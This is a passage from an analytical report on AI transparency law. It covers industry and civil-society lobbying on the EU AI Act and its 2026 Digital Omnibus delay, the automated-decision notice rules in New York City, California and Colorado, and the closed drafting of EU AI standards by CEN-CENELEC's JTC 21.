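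The text closely matches OpenAI's requests, which came first, so influence is plausible. But Microsoft and Google also argued that the burden should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, and there is a reasonable case for this, since a model's developer cannot know every purpose its customers will have. OpenAI said it wrote the paper at the request of EU policymakers. Perrigo's documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence that its requests shaped the text.

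### Model cards instead of rules

In November 2023, when negotiators were close to a deal, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, the large models that other software depends on. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would write model cards and face no penalties at first.

France had a national company in this market, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and advised it. His position gave the company good access to the French government. That does not show that he or Mistral shaped the joint paper, because governments can want to protect a national company without being asked.

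The three governments lost on the main point, because Article 53 is binding and the Commission can fine developers who ignore it. They did get something close to their preferred method, since developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. It is less clear whether the public gained. Developers normally publish model cards, but most of the documentation under Article 53 goes only to regulators on request or to companies building on the model, with protection for trade secrets. The Act requires developers to publish only a summary of training content. A researcher could have learned more from a good voluntary model card, but developers would not have been obliged to publish one.

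### What civil society groups asked for

In November 2021 European Digital Rights, Access Now and more than a hundred other organisations published a joint statement pointing out that the Commission's proposal gave no rights to the people on whom firms and governments would use AI. They asked for a right to an explanation, a way to complain, and a public register of where organisations used high-risk systems, because the Commission had planned to register only the products. In 2023 many of the same groups urged legislators to drop the exemption for systems that developers judged not to be high-risk, because it would let developers decide whether the rules applied to them.

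| Request | Made by | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Granted, with separate and lighter duties |
| Rely on labelling for realistic AI content | OpenAI | Granted, with an added duty to mark content in machine-readable form |
| Exempt tools that only assist a human decision | OpenAI | Largely granted, but developers must register exempt systems |
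| Self-regulation and model cards for foundation models | France, Germany, Italy | Refused, though a voluntary code can show compliance |
| Right to an explanation | Civil society groups | Granted in a narrower form than Parliament wanted |
| Public register of uses as well as products | Civil society groups | Granted for public authorities, not for private firms in general |
| No exemption based on the developer's own judgement | Civil society groups | Refused |

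Companies had the most success influencing which systems the strict duties cover, while civil society groups had the most success adding new rights and records. The companies' gains can undo those of civil society groups, because Article 86 grants a right to an explanation only for high-risk systems. If a recruitment company decides that its tool is not high-risk because it only prepares files for a human recruiter, a rejected candidate has no claim under that article.

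### The Digital Omnibus

Companies asked to postpone the high-risk rules before they took effect. In July 2025 executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties. The Commission proposed amendments that November. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in operation.

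The Commission also had a practical reason. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were many of the national authorities. Without a standard, developers would have had to guess what "sufficiently transparent" required. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm alert, noted that many had considered the original timetable unrealistic.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring. It postponed them by twelve months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Companies had asked for two years. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

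Developers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, this extension did not cover the other labelling duties, such as disclosing deepfakes.

Legislators did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a bank can argue that until then there are no high-risk systems whose decisions it must explain.

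The delay also enlarges a permanent exemption. The rules do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A system qualifies if the developer sold even one unit of the same type and model before that date. The 2024 Act contained a similar exemption, but the later date extends it to sixteen more months of products. A lender could buy a scoring tool in 2027 and, without a significant design change, never owe its applicants an explanation under the AI Act. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030.

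The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 13, 53 and 86 unchanged, but several amendments affect who learns what.

- The Commission can limit Article 13, among other requirements, for AI in certain regulated products if the law on those products protects people equally well. It has to specify the cases by August 2027. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, and the result will depend on how strictly it judges "equivalent".
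- Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights now obtain a firm's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act nationally. They keep any power to ask firms directly under other laws.
- A company whose system someone else turns into a high-risk one must give the new developer documentation and tell it about known failures, unless it had ruled out such uses. The Act already required cooperation, but the list of what to hand over is new, and so is the threat of a fine.
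- The Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, can order access to a system and explanations of it.

The last two changes increase transparency to other companies and to a regulator. The clearest loss of transparency is in the public register. Developers who decide that a system in a high-risk field is exempt must still register it. The Commission had proposed to abolish this duty, but Parliament and the Council refused, calling registration crucial for public accountability. However, they deleted two of the items that developers had to enter, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the countries in which the system was available. SpringLex (2024) reproduces the old list.

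A developer of recruitment software now enters in the register only which of the Act's conditions for exemption it relies on, for example that the software performs a narrow procedural task. A rejected candidate, a trade union or a journalist can no longer read even a summary of the developer's reasoning, or find out from the register whether the software is on sale in their country. The change saves the developer little, since it must still write down its reasoning, which national authorities can ask for.

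## Notices and explanations for automated decisions in New York City, California and Colorado, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act requires an explanation only for systems on its high-risk list. New York City, California and Colorado instead base their rules on how much a tool contributed to a decision. An employer that uses software to sort job applicants must notify them if the software contributed enough, and each government had to define "enough". That definition matters more to a business than the length of the notice, because a business whose tool falls outside it doesn't have to send one.

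### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to automated tools that screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates at least ten business days in advance which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The law does not require the employer to tell candidates why they were rejected.

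The law applies only if the tool's score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published a draft definition of that phrase in September 2022. Under that draft, a tool met the test if the employer relied on its output alone, gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or used it to overrule or modify a conclusion reached some other way. Employers, software vendors and advocacy groups commented, and the department published a second draft in December and final rules in April 2023, which omitted the words "or modify".

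The comments therefore explain only a small part of the narrowing. Most of it was already in the first draft, which turned "substantially assist" into something close to "outweigh everything else". Under the final rules, an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight is outside the law because the score does not outweigh the interview, and candidates can't see those weights.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or had no tool that met its definition, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the definition and need not publish that decision.

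A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city department's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. That number is a poor measure of how well employers comply, because a candidate who gets no notice usually does not know there is anything to complain about.

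### California's three definitions

California's privacy agency had to write rules giving people access to information about automated decisions and a way to opt out of them. It narrowed its definition of the technology covered with each major version of the rules.

- In November 2023 the draft covered technology that makes a decision or *facilitates* a human one.
- The formal proposal of November 2024 covered technology that replaces human decision-making or *substantially facilitates* it, for example when a manager uses a score as a key factor.
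- The final rules of September 2025 cover only technology that *replaces or substantially replaces* human decision-making.

Between the last two versions, the California Chamber of Commerce and technology associations argued in letters that the agency had exceeded its authority and would impose heavy costs. Governor Gavin Newsom also warned the agency about costs and unintended consequences. The final text moved in the direction the businesses wanted soon after they asked, which is fairly good evidence that they influenced it, although the governor's letter may have had more influence.

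*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that under the final test, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

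Before using the technology on someone whose case the rules cover, a business must tell them which categories of personal information affect the output, what part a human plays, and how it would make the decision if they opted out. Afterwards, they can ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with some exceptions for hiring and admissions.

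A business can avoid all of these requirements by assigning a trained reviewer with real authority, which may improve its decisions. But in the experiments, clinicians who were free to reject a model's advice still followed it when it was wrong, so a reviewer's authority does not show that the software had little effect. California's definition still treats that authority as sufficient, so the applicant gets no notice that might lead her to ask about the software.

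### Colorado replaces its first act

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, a broad AI act aimed at discrimination by high-risk systems in *consequential decisions*, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the act covered any AI output that "assists" in such a decision and is "capable of altering" the outcome. That would include nearly every AI score a recruiter reads.

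The act never took effect. One bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have applied some of the act's requirements only to systems that make a decision or are its "principal basis", a test closer to New York's. The state eventually chose a test between the two. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals the 2024 provisions and reenacts that part of the state's consumer protection law with new requirements, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

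Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*, a law firm's summary, lists the requirements that were removed: mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and a duty of reasonable care. The remaining requirements are mostly about transparency. The act no longer requires a company to examine its system for discrimination, but the company must tell people about the system's part in decisions that go against them.

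The 2026 act applies to a system that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The system's output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes an earlier proposal with almost the same wording. The legislature evidently took its test from that proposal, but the similarity doesn't show who in the work group wanted it. ZwillGen calls the new test somewhat narrower than the old one because an output must now affect the outcome, not just be capable of affecting it. Unlike California, Colorado has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews.

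A company that uses such a system must give general notice of it, which can be a prominent public statement. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to describe the decision and the system's role in it, and to explain their rights. They can then ask for the personal data the system used, correct factual errors, and have a person review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the duties of developers and of companies using their systems, according to IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Law*, so an applicant who receives a useless notice cannot sue over it under this act.

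### What the August draft required

The legislature told the attorney general to write detailed rules for these duties by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft on 11 August, goes much further than the statute's "plain language description".

- The notice must give the principal reasons for the outcome. "Internal standards" is too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough.
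- If a reason was an inference, the company must identify the inference and the data behind it. If a reason was a score, the company must disclose the score. One example is a tenant charged a higher deposit because a system rated her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.
- Any factor that led to automatic denial must appear in the notice.
- On request, the company must name each source of data, including data brokers, courts, schools and employers, and trace data bought from a broker back to its origin.
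- On request, the company must also supply every piece of personal data the system used about her, along with its final score, rank or prediction.

A company "does not comply" if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why its system influenced the decision. *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, called this an "explainability mandate" that in effect prohibits any system that cannot produce individual explanations. The letter is largely right about the effect, since a landlord who cannot find out why the software rated a tenant as risky would have to stop using it for such decisions or break the rule. That restriction is reasonable when the tenant loses a home, but the department set no method for measuring whether an explanation is accurate, and neither had NIST.

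The landlord also depends on the software's developer for information. In the August draft, developers "should" supply instructions for working out the main factors behind an output, but only "as appropriate". They may withhold trade secrets if they name the legal authority for doing so and still give enough information to meet the act's requirements. If a developer supplies little, the landlord fails to comply.

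The draft lets a lender use its federal refusal notice to give the reasons for a refusal, provided the lender adds the information Colorado requires about the system and the applicant's rights. The Chamber wanted the federal notice alone to be enough.

### Two meanings of "de minimis"

The August draft left open how to define material influence. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law offered two standards and asked the public to choose between them.

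Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It does not become de minimis merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, which may be the case when other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. A score that accounts for a quarter of a hiring decision is not trivial in the ordinary sense, but an employer could argue that it is de minimis under Standard 2.

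Under both standards, the department will presume that a score, rank or recommendation influenced a decision if it concerns the person affected, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen the information she saw, and it is consistent with the outcome. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence. Under Standard 2, it could show that a knowledgeable person with the authority to decide independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

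Businesses had argued for a higher threshold before the draft appeared. In July, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, pointed out that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's "replace or substantially replace". California had adopted that wording less than a year earlier, after business lobbying, and businesses were now citing it to argue for narrower rules in Colorado. Crenshaw's September letter also cited California and asked for Standard 2.

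The department published a revised draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules*, the Chamber's letter for the hearing on 26 October, thanked the department for adopting Standard 2 and for other "constructive revisions". This is decent evidence that business comments influenced the draft, since the department had two texts to choose from and picked the one the Chamber asked for. But the department had written both texts itself, did not go as far as California, and kept the presumption.

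The table applies each definition to the same case, in which a recruiter gives a software score half the weight and her own interview the other half. She understands the score and is free to ignore it.

| Definition | Test | Does the candidate get the law's protection? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, final rules 2023 | Score is the only factor, outweighs every other, or overrules a human conclusion | No |
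| California, proposal 2024 | Score is a key factor in a human decision | Yes |
| California, final rules 2025 | No real human involvement | No, if the recruiter analyses the score with other information |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Score assists and could alter the outcome | Yes |
| Colorado, October 2026 draft | Score is a substantial factor and affects the outcome, presumed if the outcome matches | Yes, unless the employer rebuts the presumption |
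| US Chamber's proposal | Depends on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review, with no presumption from a matching outcome | Probably not |

In a note to employers on the August draft, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips said the choice of standard would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

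### The presumption of influence

In his October letter, Crenshaw asks the department to remove the part of the presumption that depends on whether the outcome matches the software's output. He argues that it "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger it. A more accurate tool would therefore trigger it more often. He adds that it makes human review seem pointless, although the statute treats review as a protection.

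Simply deleting the condition would widen the presumption to cover decisions that a company made against the software's advice. The Chamber therefore wants to replace the condition with the factors that a company can now use to rebut the presumption: the reviewer's authority and knowledge, her independent review, and her freedom to reject the result.

The Chamber is right that a recruiter's agreement with the software does not prove that the software influenced her, but under the draft a company can rebut the presumption by showing that she judged independently. The dispute is about who has to produce the evidence. The employer knows what the recruiter opened, in what order, and how often she has disagreed with the software. The applicant knows none of this, and the attorney general would know it only after an investigation. Without the presumption, an employer with no records would be better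 off than under the draft, because nobody could show that the score affected the decision.

The presumption would burden employers, who would have to document the reasoning behind ordinary rejections. Some would send the notice to everyone to be safe. Notifying an applicant whose score made no difference is a nuisance for the employer but does the applicant little harm.

The Chamber also wants the department to confirm that tools applying fixed criteria set by people, such as an automatic cutoff, are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. This is a weak reason to withhold a notice. With an automatic cutoff, the software's result decides the outcome, so one wrong entry in an applicant's file can exclude her. Such decisions are also the easiest to explain. In one example in the August draft, the company simply states that a credit score of 580 was an automatic denial factor.

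### Naming the sources of data

The October draft still requires companies to identify data sources by name, and presumes that a company knows which sources its vendor used. The Chamber wants companies to name only categories of sources, such as "public records" or "consumer reporting agencies". At a minimum, it wants them to have to name only the sources that supplied data to them directly.

It argues that the act's phrase "types, categories, and sources of personal data" wouldn't need the word "categories" if companies had to name every source. But the categories in that phrase describe the data. A tenant who learns that a record came from a particular county court still doesn't know whether it concerned an eviction or a traffic fine, so she needs both the category and the source. In September the Chamber had itself observed that Colorado's privacy act is built around categories and not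 sources, which suggests the legislature meant something different when it wrote "sources" in 2026.

The feasibility argument is better. A small landlord who subscribes to a screening service may not know where the service gets its information, and may be unable to trace it through several brokers. The vendor is much better placed to know, or to find out from its suppliers. In August the department asked whether vendors should have to help companies answer such requests. A duty on vendors would remove much of the difficulty without hiding the sources' names.

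The Chamber also objects to displaying the list where anyone can read it. Under the August draft, a company could not ask people to prove their identity before giving them this information, so competitors and fraudsters could see it too. The department could address this by sending the names only to the person affected, along with her data.

### Scores and the fear of cheating

Third, the Chamber asks that companies be allowed to withhold a system's final score, rank or prediction. Crenshaw argues that these outputs often come from proprietary risk, credit or fraud models, and that disclosing them would harm competition and help people commit fraud, "particularly where a disclosed score could be used to reverse-engineer a model's logic". He proposes that companies instead disclose the categories of data behind the score.

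Applicants can reverse engineer some scoring formulas by pooling their inputs and scores, and this is more likely when the formula is simple. If a scorecard adds five inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, to a starting value, an outsider has six unknowns to find. One applicant who knows her inputs and her score has one equation, which tells her almost nothing about the weights. Six applicants with sufficiently different inputs have six equations and can solve for the whole formula. If the company rounds its scores, they need more people and get approximate weights. If the model has hundreds of inputs that affect one another, they may need many thousands of people.

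The risk comes from pooling and is greatest for simple models. Knowing the formula helps someone cheat only if she can change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. A job applicant can add a keyword to her CV in a minute, but a prospective tenant can't easily invent three years of rent payments that the landlord will check. If the tenant starts paying on time because the score rewards it, the landlord gets the reliable payments he wanted.

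Credit scoring is the best available test of the Chamber's fear. American consumers have long been able to see their scores and credit files, and lenders still use the scores. But the information in credit files comes mostly from third parties, which makes it harder to fake than a CV, so this experience is less reassuring about hiring tools.

The Chamber's argument is strongest for fraud detection, because a thief can test one stolen card after another and learn from each result. California responded by letting businesses omit trade secrets and information that would compromise their ability to resist fraud. Colorado's August draft also let a company omit trade secrets from the notice if it told the person it was withholding something. A narrow exception for fraud models would address the objection better than a rule that also lets companies hide a tenant's deposit score.

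Withholding scores also makes discrimination harder to detect. Pooled scores might reveal a formula to a competitor, but they would also let a union or a journalist compare the scores of men and women with similar records. Colorado dropped the 2024 act's impact assessments, so comparisons by outsiders may be one of the few ways left to notice discrimination under the state's revised law. A score is less useful to a single applicant. She cannot tell the cutoff from a score of 41 out of 100, and the August draft allowed companies to publish the range of results but did not require them to.

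### One job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job. The employer's software scores her on her CV, an online test and a work history the vendor bought from a data broker. The broker has confused her with someone of the same name, so the file shows three jobs in two years. The software infers she is likely to leave and scores her 41 out of 100. A recruiter reads the score and the CV and rejects her. Assume that federal credit-reporting law does not apply to the broker's file, so she gets no federal notice.

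The score is about her, the recruiter saw it, and the rejection is consistent with it, so the department would presume that the score influenced the decision. If the employer cannot rebut that presumption, it owes her a notice. The middle column of the table uses the notice rules from August and the source and score rules that the Chamber was still contesting in October. The last column assumes that the employer accepts that the act applies. It also includes the Chamber's September request to limit the first notice, which the Chamber's October letter incorporates.

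| What she asks | Department's drafts | Chamber's version |
|---|---|---|
| Did software play a part? | Yes, with its role and the recruiter's | Yes, with its role |
| Why was I rejected? | An inference from her work history that she would leave | A plain-language description of the decision, without specific reasons |
| What was my score? | 41 out of 100 | Withheld |
| Where did the data come from? | The broker and the original source, by name | "Data brokers" and "application data" |
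| What did the file contain? | Every input, including the three jobs | Her personal data on request, since the act itself grants this |
| Can I correct it? | Yes, followed by a new decision | Yes, though the score itself is not correctable |

She could find the error under either version if she asked for her data. Under the drafts she would have a reason to ask, because a notice about job-hopping would surprise someone who has had the same employer for ten years. She would also learn which broker to write to. Without the broker's name, she could correct this employer's copy, but the next employer that buys the file would reject her too.

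Under the August draft, if the employer did not get the work history from her and has no documents to support it, her word is enough to establish that it is wrong. The employer must then redo the decision with the correct data and send her the result.

The two versions differ more when the employer concludes that the act does not apply. Under the Chamber's version, the employer could conclude this because the recruiter understood the job, read the CV and had the authority to disagree, and the applicant would receive an ordinary rejection email. Under the October draft, the employer could reach the same conclusion, but it would need evidence of the recruiter's independent review if the attorney general asked.

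A consumer may also want a person to reconsider the decision. The August draft called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision, and barred the use of automated tools in the review. The Chamber asked for AI-assisted review to be allowed. It also objected to a line stating that a reversal indicates a meaningful review, because the line implies that upholding a decision does not. That objection is sound. The draft also offered consumers less than it appeared to. In its example of a shopper refused a store credit card, the reviewer checks only that the software worked as intended and that her credit score was below the threshold. If someone else's debt had lowered her score, the review would miss the error unless she found it herself.

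### The replies and the unfinished rules

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote to the department at the same stages as the Chamber. In July they welcomed the rulemaking in EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). By October they called the proposed rules a positive step but too weak, while the Chamber thought the October draft still covered too much. EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

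In a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that a right to human review needs more than an invitation to appeal, because a person has to be able to identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. The accountant's case supports this. From a notice listing data categories, she would learn that the employer considered her work history, which she would have assumed anyway.

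Other business groups joined the Chamber at the October deadline. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other industries objected to possible conflicts with existing laws and to the short time for compliance. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules. The department had offered only a statement that the attorney general would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw correctly replied that the statement does not bind the attorney general. It also gives applicants no assurance, since a vague notice is seldom an egregious violation.

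Written comments on the October draft were due by 26 October, and the Chamber expected the final rules only shortly before they take effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date. Davis Polk adds that this depends on the attorney general completing the required rules by then.

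## Technical standards and codes of practice under the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent". How much transparency is sufficient will depend largely on documents that the EU has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to produce. A committee of experts is negotiating these documents under confidentiality rules. Developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice instead. In Colorado, the attorney general has a comparable job, writing the text that will settle what "materially influences" means, but anyone can read the drafts.

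### What a harmonised standard does

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. For example, the law requires toys to be safe, and standards bodies work out how flammable they may be. In February 2026, the European Commission described how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

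1. The Commission asks a standards organisation for standards. It did so for AI in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. The request covers several articles on high-risk systems, including Article 13 on transparency.
2. A committee drafts them. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021.
3. CEN and CENELEC put the draft out to a public enquiry, which interested parties can join through the national standards bodies. The national bodies then hold a formal vote.
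4. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance only from that last step. Suppose the standard required the maker of a recruitment tool to cover five topics in its instructions to employers. If the maker covered all five, its tool would be presumed transparent enough, and a regulator who thought employers needed a sixth topic would have to overcome that presumption.

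A company may show compliance without following the standard, but it would have to guess what the regulator will accept. Companies assess most high-risk systems themselves before selling them, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. A company can therefore check its own product against a standard that its employees helped to write.

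The Commission is the main safeguard. In a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail and check the final drafts. The Commission accepts this but says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements. It can refuse to publish a standard's reference and can write its own "common specifications" if the standard falls short. Parliament and national governments can also object after publication.

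The Commission plans to assess the AI standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and they must concern the product, not the competence or resources of its maker. Tests must be reproducible. If a definition of transparency met these criteria, a product could be tested against it and fail.

### How a committee reaches agreement

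A company takes part in JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, rather than joining directly. It pays the body a membership fee, and its employee sits on the body's "mirror committee", which settles the national position on AI standards. The body can then appoint that employee to JTC 21. Experts draft the standards in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus, but only the national delegations vote on the drafts.

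Companies with offices in many countries have an advantage because each office can join its own national body. An expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands and made much the same point, which looked like consensus until the expert realised they all had the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company with an existing internal policy can supply the first text.

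Edelman described how, over several decades, courts came to define compliance by firms' own procedures. A standards committee can do this in one meeting by writing the procedures directly into the document that defines compliance.

EU law guarantees small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers a place in standard-setting. One organisation represents each interest, and it receives EU money to take part but has no vote. The European Commission gives the consumer body, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. These sums cover standards in every field, from machinery to toys. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that gathering feedback and attending the meetings was a full-time job. A participant from another non-profit needed nine months just to get access to documents.

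These groups have some influence over the standards. The small-business organisation leads the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the drafting. A group that can change the wording in a working group may have less need for a vote, although the national delegations can still undo its changes.

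Experts who contribute text to standards assign the rights to exploit it to CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished documents. The experts typically pay their own travel costs. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified public access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission interprets the ruling as applying only once it has published a standard's reference, so drafts, agendas and minutes remain closed to the public.

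### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who claimed to be involved in the committee or whom others described as involved. It also counted the members of three national committees that do publish lists.

| Committee | People counted | Companies and consultancies | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
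|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (found online) | 143 | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Not given |

Four of the people on JTC 21 worked for Microsoft at the time and four for IBM. But more than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, and about a quarter from American ones. The sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It may also overrepresent consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, because they have much more reason than civil servants to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises their membership.

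The European Commission has described the committee's membership in two different ways. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, relying on a questionnaire that the inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025.

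The counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory reached 55% by adding 24 consultants to 54 company employees, who alone make up 38% of its sample. If the consultants who answered the questionnaire called themselves independent, both figures could be right. A consultant's client may be a hospital or Microsoft, and JTC 21's members cannot tell which, because consultants do not have to declare their clients. The questionnaire's results are behind a login, so the public cannot check the definition of "independents".

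Membership counts also show little about who does the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow it and at most five write the standards. Those who write matter more than the other members, but the available counts do not identify them.

### Expertise and secrecy

Defenders of industry's role argue that few other people have the knowledge or the time to write standards. The European Commission wrote that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to standards work. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission said would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

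A committee deciding how to test whether an explanation matches a model's calculation needs people who have built such tests, and many of them work for companies. That expertise is a poor reason to rely on company staff when deciding who should receive the explanation. An engineer at a software company knows no more than a trade unionist about what a rejected job applicant needs, and her employer has an interest in the answer.

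The argument about conflicts of interest addresses only part of the complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. Publishing a Microsoft employee's affiliation would not require any change to the terms on which she takes part.

The confidentiality rules in the code of conduct bar participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without prior consent "when using information received but not included in official minutes". This condition makes the rules a little narrower than critics suggest, and Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the ban without it. In practice, people seem to read the ban broadly, since one participant from a non-profit felt unable even to discuss who was on the committee.

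When the campaigners asked for the affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes, the Commission said that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations. Yet it told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI unit can open JTC 21's folders. Commission officials can therefore follow the drafting, but outsiders cannot use the public's right of access to EU documents to do the same.

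In an April 2026 letter, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that on 25 November she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and would review their work properly, but she encouraged it to press them to be more open.

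Influence on JTC 21's transparency standards is hard to study because the working drafts circulate only inside the standards bodies. A company could get a sentence weakened without leaving a public trace. NIST, by contrast, published its draft principles, and the letters from banks and advocacy groups survive, so a reader can match requests to changes.

### Transparency in the international standards

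The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) described the European committee as a way to support SC 42's work. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 at the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's report. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts.

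The most relevant of these texts is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 12792. SC 42 prepared it with JTC 21, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) records its adoption as a European standard in November 2025. The introduction describes transparency as "the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system" and refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989, an earlier standard on AI terminology.

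Almost anyone could probably meet this description. A vendor that tells an employer what its recruitment tool is for has given a stakeholder relevant information. The introduction lists what the information "can include", such as limitations, data and design choices, but none of it is compulsory. The word "stakeholders" leaves open whether job applicants must receive any information, much as NIST's phrase "the intended consumer(s)" leaves open whether they must receive explanations.

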